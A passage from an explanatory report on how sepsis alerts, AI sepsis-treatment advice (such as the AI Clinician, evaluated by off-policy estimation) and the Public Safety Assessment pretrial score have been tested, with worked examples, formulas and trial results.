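| B | 5 | – | – | – | Went home at hour 5 |
| C | 12 | 35 | 12 | 12 | Went home at hour 14 |

The researchers assigned each patient their highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay if they never developed it. Patient A gets 40, B gets 5 and C gets 35. Patient A has the highest score, so the model has ranked both pairs correctly and its AUROC is 1.

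To score per prediction, they checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours. Only two of the nine predictions met this test, patient A's scores of 10 and 40. The other seven include patient A's earlier scores of 15 and 30, which came more than eight hours before sepsis. The 40 is higher than all seven, but the 10 is higher only than patient B's 5. Pairing each of the two scores with each of the seven gives 14 pairs. The model ranked 8 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.57.

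With muting, patient A's alert at hour 6 blocks further alerts until hour 14, so nobody sees the score of 40 at hour 12, three hours before the sepsis begins. Tuttle and colleagues think this happens often, because patients who will develop sepsis tend to set off early false alarms that block later, more useful alerts.

The per-patient method favors the model in several ways. It picks the best score near the onset of sepsis, which nobody could do at the time without knowing when sepsis would begin. It also ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis usually go home quickly (after a median of 4.7 hours at Tufts, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis), which leaves little time for a false alarm.

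The per-prediction method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but its results depend on the time window and other choices. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. They also used the general version of the model, without local retraining. Either difference might help explain why their 0.62 is so far below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found per prediction.

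Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, though they found that most of the remaining ones were still false. The Tufts result, however, suggests that a hospital should first check which alerts it would lose.

### Did patients do better?

Only a comparison of patients' outcomes with and without a sepsis alert can show whether the alert helps them. Even an accurate alert may not help if the doctors already know about the sepsis or nobody responds. An alert that is often wrong may still help if it brings a few neglected patients to someone's attention.

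The best such evidence for Epic's model comes from a small randomised trial of version 1, reported in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the model as Epic's. In 2019, the trial assigned 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth to standard care, either alone or with an alert on the patient's record and a message to a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 with standard care alone. Over 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5. Doctors did not use more antibiotics overall.

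A model that performed badly in Michigan was part of an arrangement that helped patients in Cleveland. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the model rather than the pharmacist, and it covered one emergency department for five months.

A study without randomisation shows how much the choice of comparison matters. *Clinical Impact of a Sepsis Alert System Plus Electronic Sepsis Navigator* (2023) found that patients at a hospital using version 1 got antibiotics after a median of 3.33 hours, down from 6.20 hours there previously. But the median over the same period was 3.22 hours at sister hospitals with a simpler alert. The improvement probably had some other cause, or else the simpler alert worked just as well.

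Evidence on deaths is weaker. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after an alert based on Epic's model went live. They point out that the study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and that staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record more of the mild cases. Counting these patients, who were likely to survive anyway, would lower the recorded death rate even if the alert saved no one.

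*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* avoids that problem by counting deaths among all inpatients. In the four months after one health system began showing the sepsis model's output to its clinicians, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% predicted by a statistical model trained on earlier patients. That is a third fewer deaths than predicted, but only about a third of patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis. If that share held here, the alert would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis to produce the whole difference. Some of it was probably due to changes in the patients or their care that the statistical model didn't capture.

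Results for other sepsis alerts are encouraging but have similar weaknesses. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various systems and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* warns about a well-known study of a rival AI system, which compared patients whose doctors responded promptly to an alert with those whose doctors didn't. Doctors may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients would do better anyway.

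### What hospitals should check for themselves

Wong and colleagues ask every hospital that adopts version 2 to measure how well it performs on that hospital's own patients. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Wong and colleagues also want hospitals to plan how staff will sort true alerts from false ones, for example with a quick check by a bedside nurse.

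The other studies add to that list. Kamran and colleagues recommend that a hospital score only the predictions made before its doctors acted. Tuttle and colleagues want results reported per prediction as well as per patient. Dutta and colleagues advise choosing the threshold carefully and testing against the definition of sepsis that suits the intended use.

A good result for one model also doesn't show that another from the same company works. Epic sells a separate sepsis model for children, and TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports on a test of it in eight New York emergency departments. The model found 36% of the 189 sepsis cases among 166,943 visits, and 3% of its alerts were right. When it raised no alert, the child was free of sepsis 99% of the time, but sepsis was so rare that a model that never raised an alert would have done as well on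 that measure.

None of these studies sets a minimum score for a model to meet before a hospital uses it. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might be a reasonable balance between catching cases and not tiring staff. In the Massachusetts trial, version 2's positive predictive value never exceeded 50% at any threshold. Each hospital decides for itself. At Michigan, an operations committee chose version 1's threshold from a range that Epic recommended. Mass General Brigham ran its silent trial of version 2 before considering whether to use it, while the four health systems in the larger study collected their evidence after the alerts had gone live. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts to care for patients.

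In May 2025, Epic counted 125 healthcare organisations using version 1 and 78 using version 2. By August, 95 organisations, which ran 731 hospitals, were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

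## Treatment advice for sepsis: estimating what would have happened

Epic's alert predicts sepsis, so a hospital can check whether sepsis followed. Advice on how to treat sepsis is harder to check, because the outcome depends on which treatment the doctor chose. Two of the main treatments are intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Both can help blood reach the organs, but excess fluid can collect in the tissues and damage the organs. Doctors disagree about the best balance. Several research groups have built AI systems that recommend doses every few hours.

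Suppose a system recommends a vasopressor, the doctor gives fluids instead, and the patient dies. The patient might have survived with the vasopressor or died anyway, and the hospital's records can't show which. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls the effect of such a choice on an individual patient "largely unknowable", although these choices clearly affect outcomes on average. A silent trial doesn't solve the problem, because the outcome still results from the treatment the doctor chose, not the one the system recommended.

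Researchers therefore try to estimate how well a system's recommendations would have done on average, using records of other people's decisions. They call this off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each treatment for a patient in a given condition. The doctors' habits are also a policy, which researchers estimate from the records.

### Reweighting the patients

Imagine a hospital with records of 200 sepsis patients, half of them moderately ill and half severely ill.

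| Patients | Treatment | Number | Survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | Fluids | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Moderately ill | Vasopressor | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Severely ill | Fluids | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Severely ill | Vasopressor | 80 | 56 | 70% |

In all, 157 patients survived, or 78.5%. The hospital wants to evaluate a system that recommends a vasopressor for everyone. Within each severity group, patients did better with a vasopressor. But doctors gave vasopressors mainly to the severely ill, so 75% of the 100 patients who got one survived, compared with 82% of those who got fluids. This difference makes the advice look harmful.

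Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each patient a weight, which is the probability that the system would choose the treatment the patient got, divided by the probability that the doctors would. This system never chooses fluids, so patients who got fluids have a weight of 0. Moderately ill patients had a 20% chance of a vasopressor, so each one who got it has a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, and in effect represents five moderately ill patients. For the severely ill the weight is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. The estimated survival rate under the system's advice is then:

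(19 × 5 + 56 × 1.25) / (20 × 5 + 80 × 1.25) = 165 / 200 = 82.5%

So the estimate is that following the advice would save eight more of the 200 patients. With more than one decision per patient, the general formula is:

V = Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) / b(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

Here Yᵢ is patient i's outcome, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death. The patient's condition at decision t is sᵢₜ, and the treatment given is aᵢₜ. The system would choose that treatment with probability π, and the doctors would choose it with probability b. The weight is the product of the ratios π/b over all the patient's decisions.

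This method is called weighted importance sampling. Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate within the range of outcomes that patients actually had. An older version divides by the number of patients instead, and its estimates are right on average but can vary enormously. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tried the older version on sepsis records, using a scale from −100 to 100. The estimates spanned a range many orders of magnitude wider than the scale.

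### Reasons that nobody wrote down

The calculation worked because the records showed how ill each patient was. Suppose the doctors had judged this by looking at the patients and never wrote it down. The 200 patients then look alike in the records, and half of them got a vasopressor. Every vasopressor patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimate falls back to 75%, so advice that would save eight patients appears to cause seven extra deaths.

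The error can also make bad advice look good. If a system recommended fluids for everyone, 70% of patients would survive, the average of 90% and 50%. An estimate made without the information on severity would be 82%. A hospital that relied on that estimate would expect seven more survivors than under its doctors' own choices, but it would actually have 17 fewer.

Statisticians call this problem confounding. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons to expect it in sepsis care. Doctors act on how patients look and what they say, but the database seldom contains this information in usable form. Emergency patients often arrive with no medical history on file. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the recognition of sepsis and the first antibiotics, and it also affects whether the patient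 survives.

Repeated decisions make the problem worse, because the formula multiplies the ratios. If unrecorded reasons make each ratio 10% too high, a patient's weight after 13 decisions is about 3.5 times too high. Namkoong and colleagues show that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. They propose calculating the worst result consistent with a given amount of confounding, so a hospital can see how strong the unrecorded reasons would have to be to reverse the conclusion. These bounds are informative when confounding mainly affects one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival, but much less so when it affects every dose.

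No statistical test can confirm that the records contain every relevant reason, so someone who knows the disease has to judge that. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) applies similar bounds to MIMIC-III, a public database of American intensive-care records that many of these studies use. The paper says that doctors there probably relied on information missing from the database.

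### How few patients count

Even with perfect records, an estimate may depend on very few people. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if they all have the same weight. In the example above, 20 patients have a weight of 5, 80 have a weight of 1.25 and the rest have a weight of zero, so the effective sample size is 64 out of 200.

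The number of patients whose treatment matches every recommendation shrinks quickly as the number of decisions grows. If doctors independently make the recommended choice 70% of the time, only about 1% of patients will get the recommended treatment 13 times in a row. Gottesman and colleagues trained a system that made a recommendation every four hours and tested it on data from 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every decision. Even when they tested a policy of always giving the treatment that doctors most often chose, only 167 patients had received treatment that matched it throughout.

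The patients who match also tend to be unusual. The 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Suppose doctors in the invented hospital had given every severely ill patient a vasopressor. A system that recommended vasopressors for the moderately ill and fluids for the severely ill would have an estimated survival rate of 95%, because no severely ill patient would count toward the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues saw this with real records. One estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above both their AI system and the doctors, because the only patients who counted had needed neither treatment.

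### The AI Clinician and its critics

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known system of this kind, the AI Clinician. It uses reinforcement learning, a method that learns a sequence of choices from the rewards that follow them. Komorowski and colleagues sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups. Every four hours, the system chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, aiming to keep the patient alive for 90 days. According to IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*, it learned from 17,000 cases and then made recommendations for 79,000 others. Komorowski and colleagues reported that its choices had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors', and that deaths were lowest among patients whose doses had matched its advice.

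Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors in most of the original researchers' 500 repetitions of their analysis. Jeter and colleagues argued that the scoring method gave almost no weight to difficult cases in which the system disagreed with the doctors, so recommending a different treatment could keep a patient's death from lowering the system's score. They also rebuilt the system using data from 5,366 patients and showed the chart of one patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

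Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug score reflected only the healthiest patients, since nobody else had gone without treatment. They wrote that the AI Clinician's advice was quite different from no treatment because, on average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. They objected that the critics had built a different model from a small part of the data, and that one patient's chart proves little. They described their work as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to guide treatment.

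The objection to the rebuilt system is fair, and the explanation of the no-drug score is convincing. But that explanation also means the scoring method can rank an obviously dangerous policy above the doctors, so a high score for the AI Clinician is weak evidence without other support. Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment over 5% of the time in more than two-thirds of the 750 groups. But 5% is a low rate of agreement for a sequence of decisions, because at that rate only one patient in 8,000 will match three recommendations in a row.

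The lower death rate among patients whose doses matched the advice doesn't provide much support either. A few months before the AI Clinician was published, Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's five creators, had shown that almost any policy can produce this pattern. They plotted death rates against the gap between the dose their own system recommended and the dose the patient got. The curve was U-shaped, with the lowest death rate where the gap was zero. But they got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. If a policy never treats anyone, the gap is the dose the patient got, and sicker patients get larger doses and die more often.

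The advice could also be unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues retrained a simplified system on the same data with different random starting points, the new versions matched the original on only 26% of treatments. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* also found that the random starting point, the length of the time steps and the definition of the reward could each change what a sepsis system recommended.

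### A good average that hid the hard cases

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system on past records and then, in late 2025, with doctors (*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*). For each patient, the system finds the 100 most similar past cases, groups them by which of 12 treatment plans they got, and recommends the plan with the lowest death rate.

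The researchers evaluated the system using weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients whose records it hadn't been trained on. Each patient scored 15 points for surviving or −15 for dying, with small adjustments for changes in how ill they were. The researchers reduced the few largest weights to keep a small number of patients from dominating the estimate. The system's estimated score was 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (p = 0.003), about a tenth of the 30-point difference between survival and death.

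They then looked separately at complex cases, which they defined in four ways. The gap in the table is the system's advantage in those cases minus its advantage in all other cases.

| Patients | Share of total | System's advantage over doctors (95% interval) | Gap from other patients | p-value of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | – | – |
| Plausible treatments differ widely | 39.9% | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 | 0.026 |
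| Abnormal results in five or more categories | 21.1% | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 | 0.026 |
| Many plausible treatments | 15.9% | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 | 0.09 |
| High severity score | 26.3% | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 | 0.94 |

The system's advantage over doctors was significantly smaller in complex cases under two of the definitions. These results don't show that it was worse than doctors in those cases, because all four intervals include zero. The system did about as well with very ill patients as with others, so the problem seems to be complexity rather than severity. This matters because doctors already have guidelines for simple cases and mainly want help with difficult ones.

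### 228 physicians and six written cases

An off-policy estimate assumes that doctors follow every recommendation, which they don't. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 228 American critical-care physicians, using written descriptions of six complex cases based on real patients. One patient was an 87-year-old woman with pneumonia, a newly irregular heartbeat and falling blood pressure. Fluids might raise her blood pressure but make it harder for her to breathe.

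Each physician treated four to six of the patients, choosing among 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours. Each got one of three kinds of advice, assigned at random: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also treated one randomly chosen case without advice.

Nobody could observe how these choices would have affected the patients, so the ground truth was the opinion of five experienced specialists. They had rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the system's output. A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. The specialists had to discuss 28 of the 88 ratings because their initial scores were more than three points apart. In some cases, even the best plan scored only 5.

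Physicians made the optimal choice 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% with a single recommendation. The odds ratios below compare the odds of an optimal choice in the two groups, after adjusting for differences between cases and between physicians.

| Comparison | Optimal choices | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation vs no advice | 56.3% vs 47.1% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) | 0.077 |
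| Options to consider vs no advice | 47.9% vs 47.1% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) | 0.98 |
| Options to avoid vs no advice | 42.9% vs 47.1% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22) | 0.74 |
| Single recommendation vs options to avoid | 56.3% vs 42.9% | 2.08 (1.39 to 3.12) | 0.002 |
| Single recommendation vs options to consider | 56.3% vs 47.9% | 1.56 (1.04 to 2.34) | 0.14 |

Only the difference between a single recommendation and options to avoid was significant, so the experiment didn't establish that any form of advice was better than none. The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons, which is why one can exceed 0.05 even when the interval excludes 1. In the preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, even the significant difference was borderline (p = 0.049). One of the alternative analyses, which used a looser definition of a good choice and adjusted for the quality of the advice,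 did find a significant benefit over no advice (p = 0.008).

Physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen optimally only 31.8% of the time (95% interval 28.8% to 34.5%). Sivaraman and colleagues simulated this figure and reported no p-value for its difference from 56.3%, but the gap is far too large to be sampling error among the physicians. Everyone with this type of advice saw the same recommendation for a given case, so the figure implies that the system was right in about two of the six cases. With so few cases, a different set could give a quite different result.

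Sivaraman and colleagues use "advice adaptation" to explain how poor advice could accompany better decisions. A doctor who disagrees with a recommendation reconsiders the case and moves part of the way towards it. They arranged the plans on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and counted how often doctors chose a plan one step from the recommended one. For example, if the system recommended fluid and no vasopressor, a doctor might give the fluid but also start one vasopressor.

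Such neighbouring choices rose from 25.5% without advice to 38.8% with it when the recommendation was poor (p = 0.09), and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good (p = 0.003). These two changes differed significantly (p < 0.001), so physicians seem to have adjusted the advice more when it was poor. In those cases, neighbouring plans were also much more likely to be optimal than plans further from the recommendation.

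Physicians also somewhat over-relied on the advice. They chose the exact recommended plan 26.8% of the time, up from 8.0% without advice, and the increase didn't differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. Those who saw a misguided warning against a good plan chose that plan 4.1% of the time instead of 15.5% (p = 0.015).

Advice adaptation is plausible, but the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain their main result. Only seven participants, five of whom had seen a single recommendation, wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Adaptation can help only when a better plan is close to the recommended one. If a system's advice is badly wrong, moving halfway towards it could make the decision worse.

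### Two estimators and one patient

In November 2026, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* showed that some of these estimates depend little on patients' actual outcomes. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) built another system, in which a language model proposes treatments that doctors might choose and a second model picks the one with the best predicted outcome. They tested it on 500 patients, scoring survival as +1 and death as −1, with a small discount for time.

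The researchers used two estimators. Fitted Q evaluation trains a model to predict the eventual outcome of each treatment, then uses those predictions to estimate how patients would do under the policy. The estimate can be wrong when the policy recommends treatments that doctors rarely gave, because the model has to extrapolate. The doubly robust estimator starts from the same predictions and corrects them with patients' weighted real outcomes, so it can go wrong when a few patients have nearly all the weight.

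| Policy | Doubly robust (95% interval) | Fitted Q evaluation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | +0.567 | 500 |
| System modelled on the AI Clinician | −0.517 (−0.695 to 1.105) | +0.646 | 1.0 |
| Random treatment | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | +0.395 | 1.0 |
| New language-model system | +0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | +0.685 | 1.9 |

For the system modelled on the AI Clinician, the two estimators gave values of +0.646 and −0.517. Ignoring the discount, the first means that about 82% of patients would survive, and the second about 24%. The wide interval around the negative value includes the positive one, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. The doubly robust correction contained almost no information, because a single patient had nearly all the weight. The doubly robust estimate for random treatment was below −1, which would be worse than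 every patient dying.

Both estimators ranked the new system above the doctors, and Pei and colleagues treat this agreement as stronger evidence than either result alone. But both estimators use the same predictions, so errors in those predictions can affect both results. Even after the researchers capped 47% of the new system's ratios, its effective sample size was only 1.9 patients out of 500. The system's narrow interval also leaves out the uncertainty from training the models. At a hospital in Beijing, where the researchers retrained parts of the system and evaluated only its vasopressor advice, its advantage over doctors was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172.

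Other systems have the same problem. A model that Pei and colleagues trained simply to imitate doctors had an effective sample size of 2.46, because small differences from the doctors' estimated habits multiplied over a whole stay. They conclude that any such system needs testing on current patients before clinical use.

### What a hospital can conclude, and who has run a trial

A hospital could reasonably use these estimates to decide which advice deserves a trial, but not to decide that the advice is safe. Before taking a favourable estimate seriously, it should ask for the effective sample size, the results for complex cases, and how much unrecorded information it would take to reverse the conclusion. It should also ask how a policy of never treating anyone scores on the same test, because if that policy also beats the doctors, the test isn't measuring good care.

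Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating only treatments that doctors have often given and policies that stay close to current practice. This makes the estimates more reliable but limits the possible benefit. They suggest using records to find small changes worth exploring, and asking doctors to check whether the advice makes clinical sense.

No AI system that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis seems to have reached a randomised trial on patients. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tested a new method in February, again using only past records. A system that advises when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, also has evidence only from past records, though these included three outside datasets, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*.

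Trials of fluids and vasopressors are possible. *Personalized Hemodynamic Resuscitation Targeting Capillary Refill Time in Early Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial, run in 86 centres across 19 countries, that tested a set of rules for adjusting both treatments to the individual patient without AI. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and Howe, 2026) reports on another trial, which compared early vasopressors and limited fluid with more fluid and later vasopressors. A specialist commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal noted that more patients died in the vasopressor group, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The AI Clinician also tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor. The trial didn't test the AI Clinician, which varies its advice from patient to patient, but its results give no reason to think that a general shift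 in that direction would save lives.

How large a trial needs to be depends on how much the advice helps. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* cites an estimate that sepsis treatment models could cut deaths from around 13% to around 5%. If the benefit were that large, a trial with about 200 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. A reduction from 20% to 18% would still save many lives, but a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting it.

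The AI Clinician has come closest to such a trial. Its developers ran a silent trial called XP1 on recent patients' data in Britain's National Health Service. The study protocol, Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, gives the aim as confirming that the software worked reliably in real time. Off-duty doctors also assessed the recommendations. Their reviews can identify advice that looks dangerous but can't show whether patients would have lived longer if treated as recommended.

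The next study, XP2, was designed to run the system at the bedside in four intensive-care units, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. Syfrah lists it as observational, and its results don't seem to have been published. According to the UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, showing recommendations to doctors is meant to test whether they find the tool acceptable and to inform future clinical trials. The evidence for the AI Clinician has therefore led to permission to study it around patients, but not to rely on it for treatment.

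## Pretrial release recommendations: outcomes seen only for people who are released

Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant, if released, will miss a court date or commit a crime. A court learns these outcomes only for the defendants it releases, whereas a hospital learns whether each sepsis patient survived, whichever treatment the doctor chose. The defendants kept in jail, whose outcomes are missing, tend to be the ones who worried the judges most. A randomised trial in Wisconsin found that showing the score to the court changed some decisions but had no detectable effect on missed court dates or new arrests.

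The score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures developed from past data, according to Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*. It is a fixed formula that uses the defendant's age and eight facts about charges and criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent offence. Each jurisdiction then applies its own framework to turn the scores into a recommendation, such as cash bail or release without payment.

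The judge doesn't have to follow the recommendation. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing for a man who was accused of attacking his fiancée and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted release without payment. The court commissioner said it was a close call and followed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), so the man did not have to pay.

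### Between 9% and 49%

Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and detains the other 40. Of the 60, 9 fail, meaning they miss a court date or are arrested again. What share would have failed if the judge had released all 100?

If all 100 defendants had been released, the failure rate would have been between 9%, if none of the 40 detained people had failed, and 49%, if all of them had. The court's records can't narrow this range because they show outcomes only for the people released, which is called the selective labels problem. The 15% failure rate among those people is probably too low as an estimate for everyone, because judges try to detain the riskiest defendants.

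*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that detained defendants always appear in court. A careless analyst might therefore count them as successes, overlooking that nobody knows whether they would have failed if released. That would give a failure rate of 9%, the lowest possible figure. The paper adds that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. One method assumes that a defendant would have failed if several judges would all have detained them. If the judges shared a prejudice, the analyst would be treating it as a fact about the defendants.

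Missing outcomes can make a weak tool look accurate or a good one look useless. The table shows two invented tools, each tested on 100 defendants. In both cases, the judge released 60 people, 9 of whom failed, and detained the other 40, all of whom the tool had recommended detaining.

| Defendants | Number | Failures with tool A | Failures with tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, as the tool recommended | 40 | 2 (5%) | 6 (15%) |
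| Released, against the tool's recommendation | 20 | 7 (35%) | 3 (15%) |
| Detained, as the tool recommended (never observed) | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 30 (75%) |
| Everyone the tool recommended detaining | 60 | 8 (13%) | 33 (55%) |

Tool B separates risky defendants from safe ones much better than tool A does, but the court sees only the first two rows, which make tool A look excellent and tool B worthless. This could happen if the judge using tool A detained people whose charges sounded alarming but who would have caused no trouble. The judge using tool B might have overruled it only with good reason, for example when a relative promised to drive the defendant to court.

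### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed this problem in 2017 by comparing judges, and in 2018 Kleinberg and colleagues also used differences between judges. As *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes, the 2017 study relied on courts having assigned cases to judges almost at random. A lenient judge and a strict one should therefore see similar defendants.

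Suppose the strict judge releases 60 out of 100 defendants and 9 of those released fail, while the lenient judge releases 80 out of 100 and 16 of those released fail. Researchers can use a tool to remove the 20 it rates as riskiest from the lenient judge's 80. If only 6 of the remaining 60 fail, the lenient judge and the tool together do better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The researchers know the outcomes for all 80 because the lenient judge released them.

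The lenient judge's cases also narrow the range for the failure rate if everyone had been released. With 16 failures and 20 people detained, that rate must be between 16% and 36%. If the two judges see similar defendants, this range also applies to the strict judge's cases.

The comparison fails if the court sends harder cases to one of the judges. It gives the tool some credit for the lenient judge's work, since that judge had already detained 20 people, perhaps including the most dangerous. It also can't test a tool that would have released those 20. Researchers could instead reweight past records, as in the sepsis studies, but those records rarely include everything a judge saw and heard at a hearing.

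### What a randomised trial can measure

A randomised trial of the advice still leaves outcomes missing for people who are not released, so nobody can count all the mistakes. But Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) showed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that such a trial can measure whether the advice reduces mistakes.

Suppose there are 100 defendants in each group. Without advice, the judge releases 60, of whom 9 fail and 51 don't. With advice, the judge releases 62, of whom 8 fail and 54 don't. Let T be the number in each group who would not fail if released. Nobody knows T, but it should be about the same in both groups because defendants are assigned at random. The judge unnecessarily detains T − 51 people without advice and T − 54 with it, which is three fewer whatever T is. One fewer released defendant also fails, so the advice prevents four mistakes.

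Some mistakes may be worse than others, so the general formula weights them:

change in cost = (F₁ − F₀) + ℓ(S₀ − S₁)

Here F is the share of all defendants whom the judge releases and who fail, and S is the share whom the judge releases and who don't fail. The subscript is 1 with advice and 0 without it. The weight ℓ is the harm of detaining someone unnecessarily, relative to the harm of releasing someone who fails. In the example, with ℓ equal to 1, the change is (8 − 9) + (51 − 54), or −4 per 100 defendants.

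The method assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If defendants behaved better merely because they knew about their scores, the calculation would be wrong. Researchers don't need to know why the judge made each decision.

### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial from June 2017 to December 2019. In half of the first hearings after an arrest, the court commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the PSA. The commissioner, whom Ben-Michael and colleagues call the judge, could require cash bail or order a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment.

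This decision doesn't fully determine who stays in jail. Some defendants given cash bail pay it and go home, while others stay in jail despite a signature bond, for example because immigration authorities want to hold them. The trial therefore lacks data on how people given cash bail would have behaved if they had been given a signature bond instead.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases.

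| Decision and recommendation | Without PSA (943 cases) | With PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner and PSA both chose signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Commissioner chose signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Commissioner chose cash bail, PSA signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Commissioner and PSA both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Commissioners agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases when they couldn't see it and 75% when they could. But they required cash bail in about 25% of cases either way, so the advice changed who had to post bail more than how many people had to. Seeing the PSA had no significant effect on how often commissioners made mistakes, either by requiring unnecessary bail or by releasing people who were arrested again.

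Nobody in the trial followed the PSA automatically, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done alone. Where the PSA and the commissioner agreed, they made the same mistakes, so the comparison depends on the cases where they disagreed. In the group without advice, commissioners gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and the outcomes of those cases are known. Commissioners also required bail from 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how those 89 would have behaved if they had been given one.

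Suppose all 89 would have stayed out of trouble. The PSA would still have ordered more unnecessary bail than the commissioners if more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, and more than 89 very likely did, since only 25% of all defendants were arrested again. The full analysis, which also used the group with advice, confirmed that the PSA alone would have ordered significantly more unnecessary bail.

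| Comparison, for new arrests | Unnecessary cash bail | Signature bond followed by a new arrest | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner with PSA vs commissioner alone | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| PSA alone vs commissioner alone | More with PSA | No significant difference | Unclear overall, more with PSA for non-white defendants |

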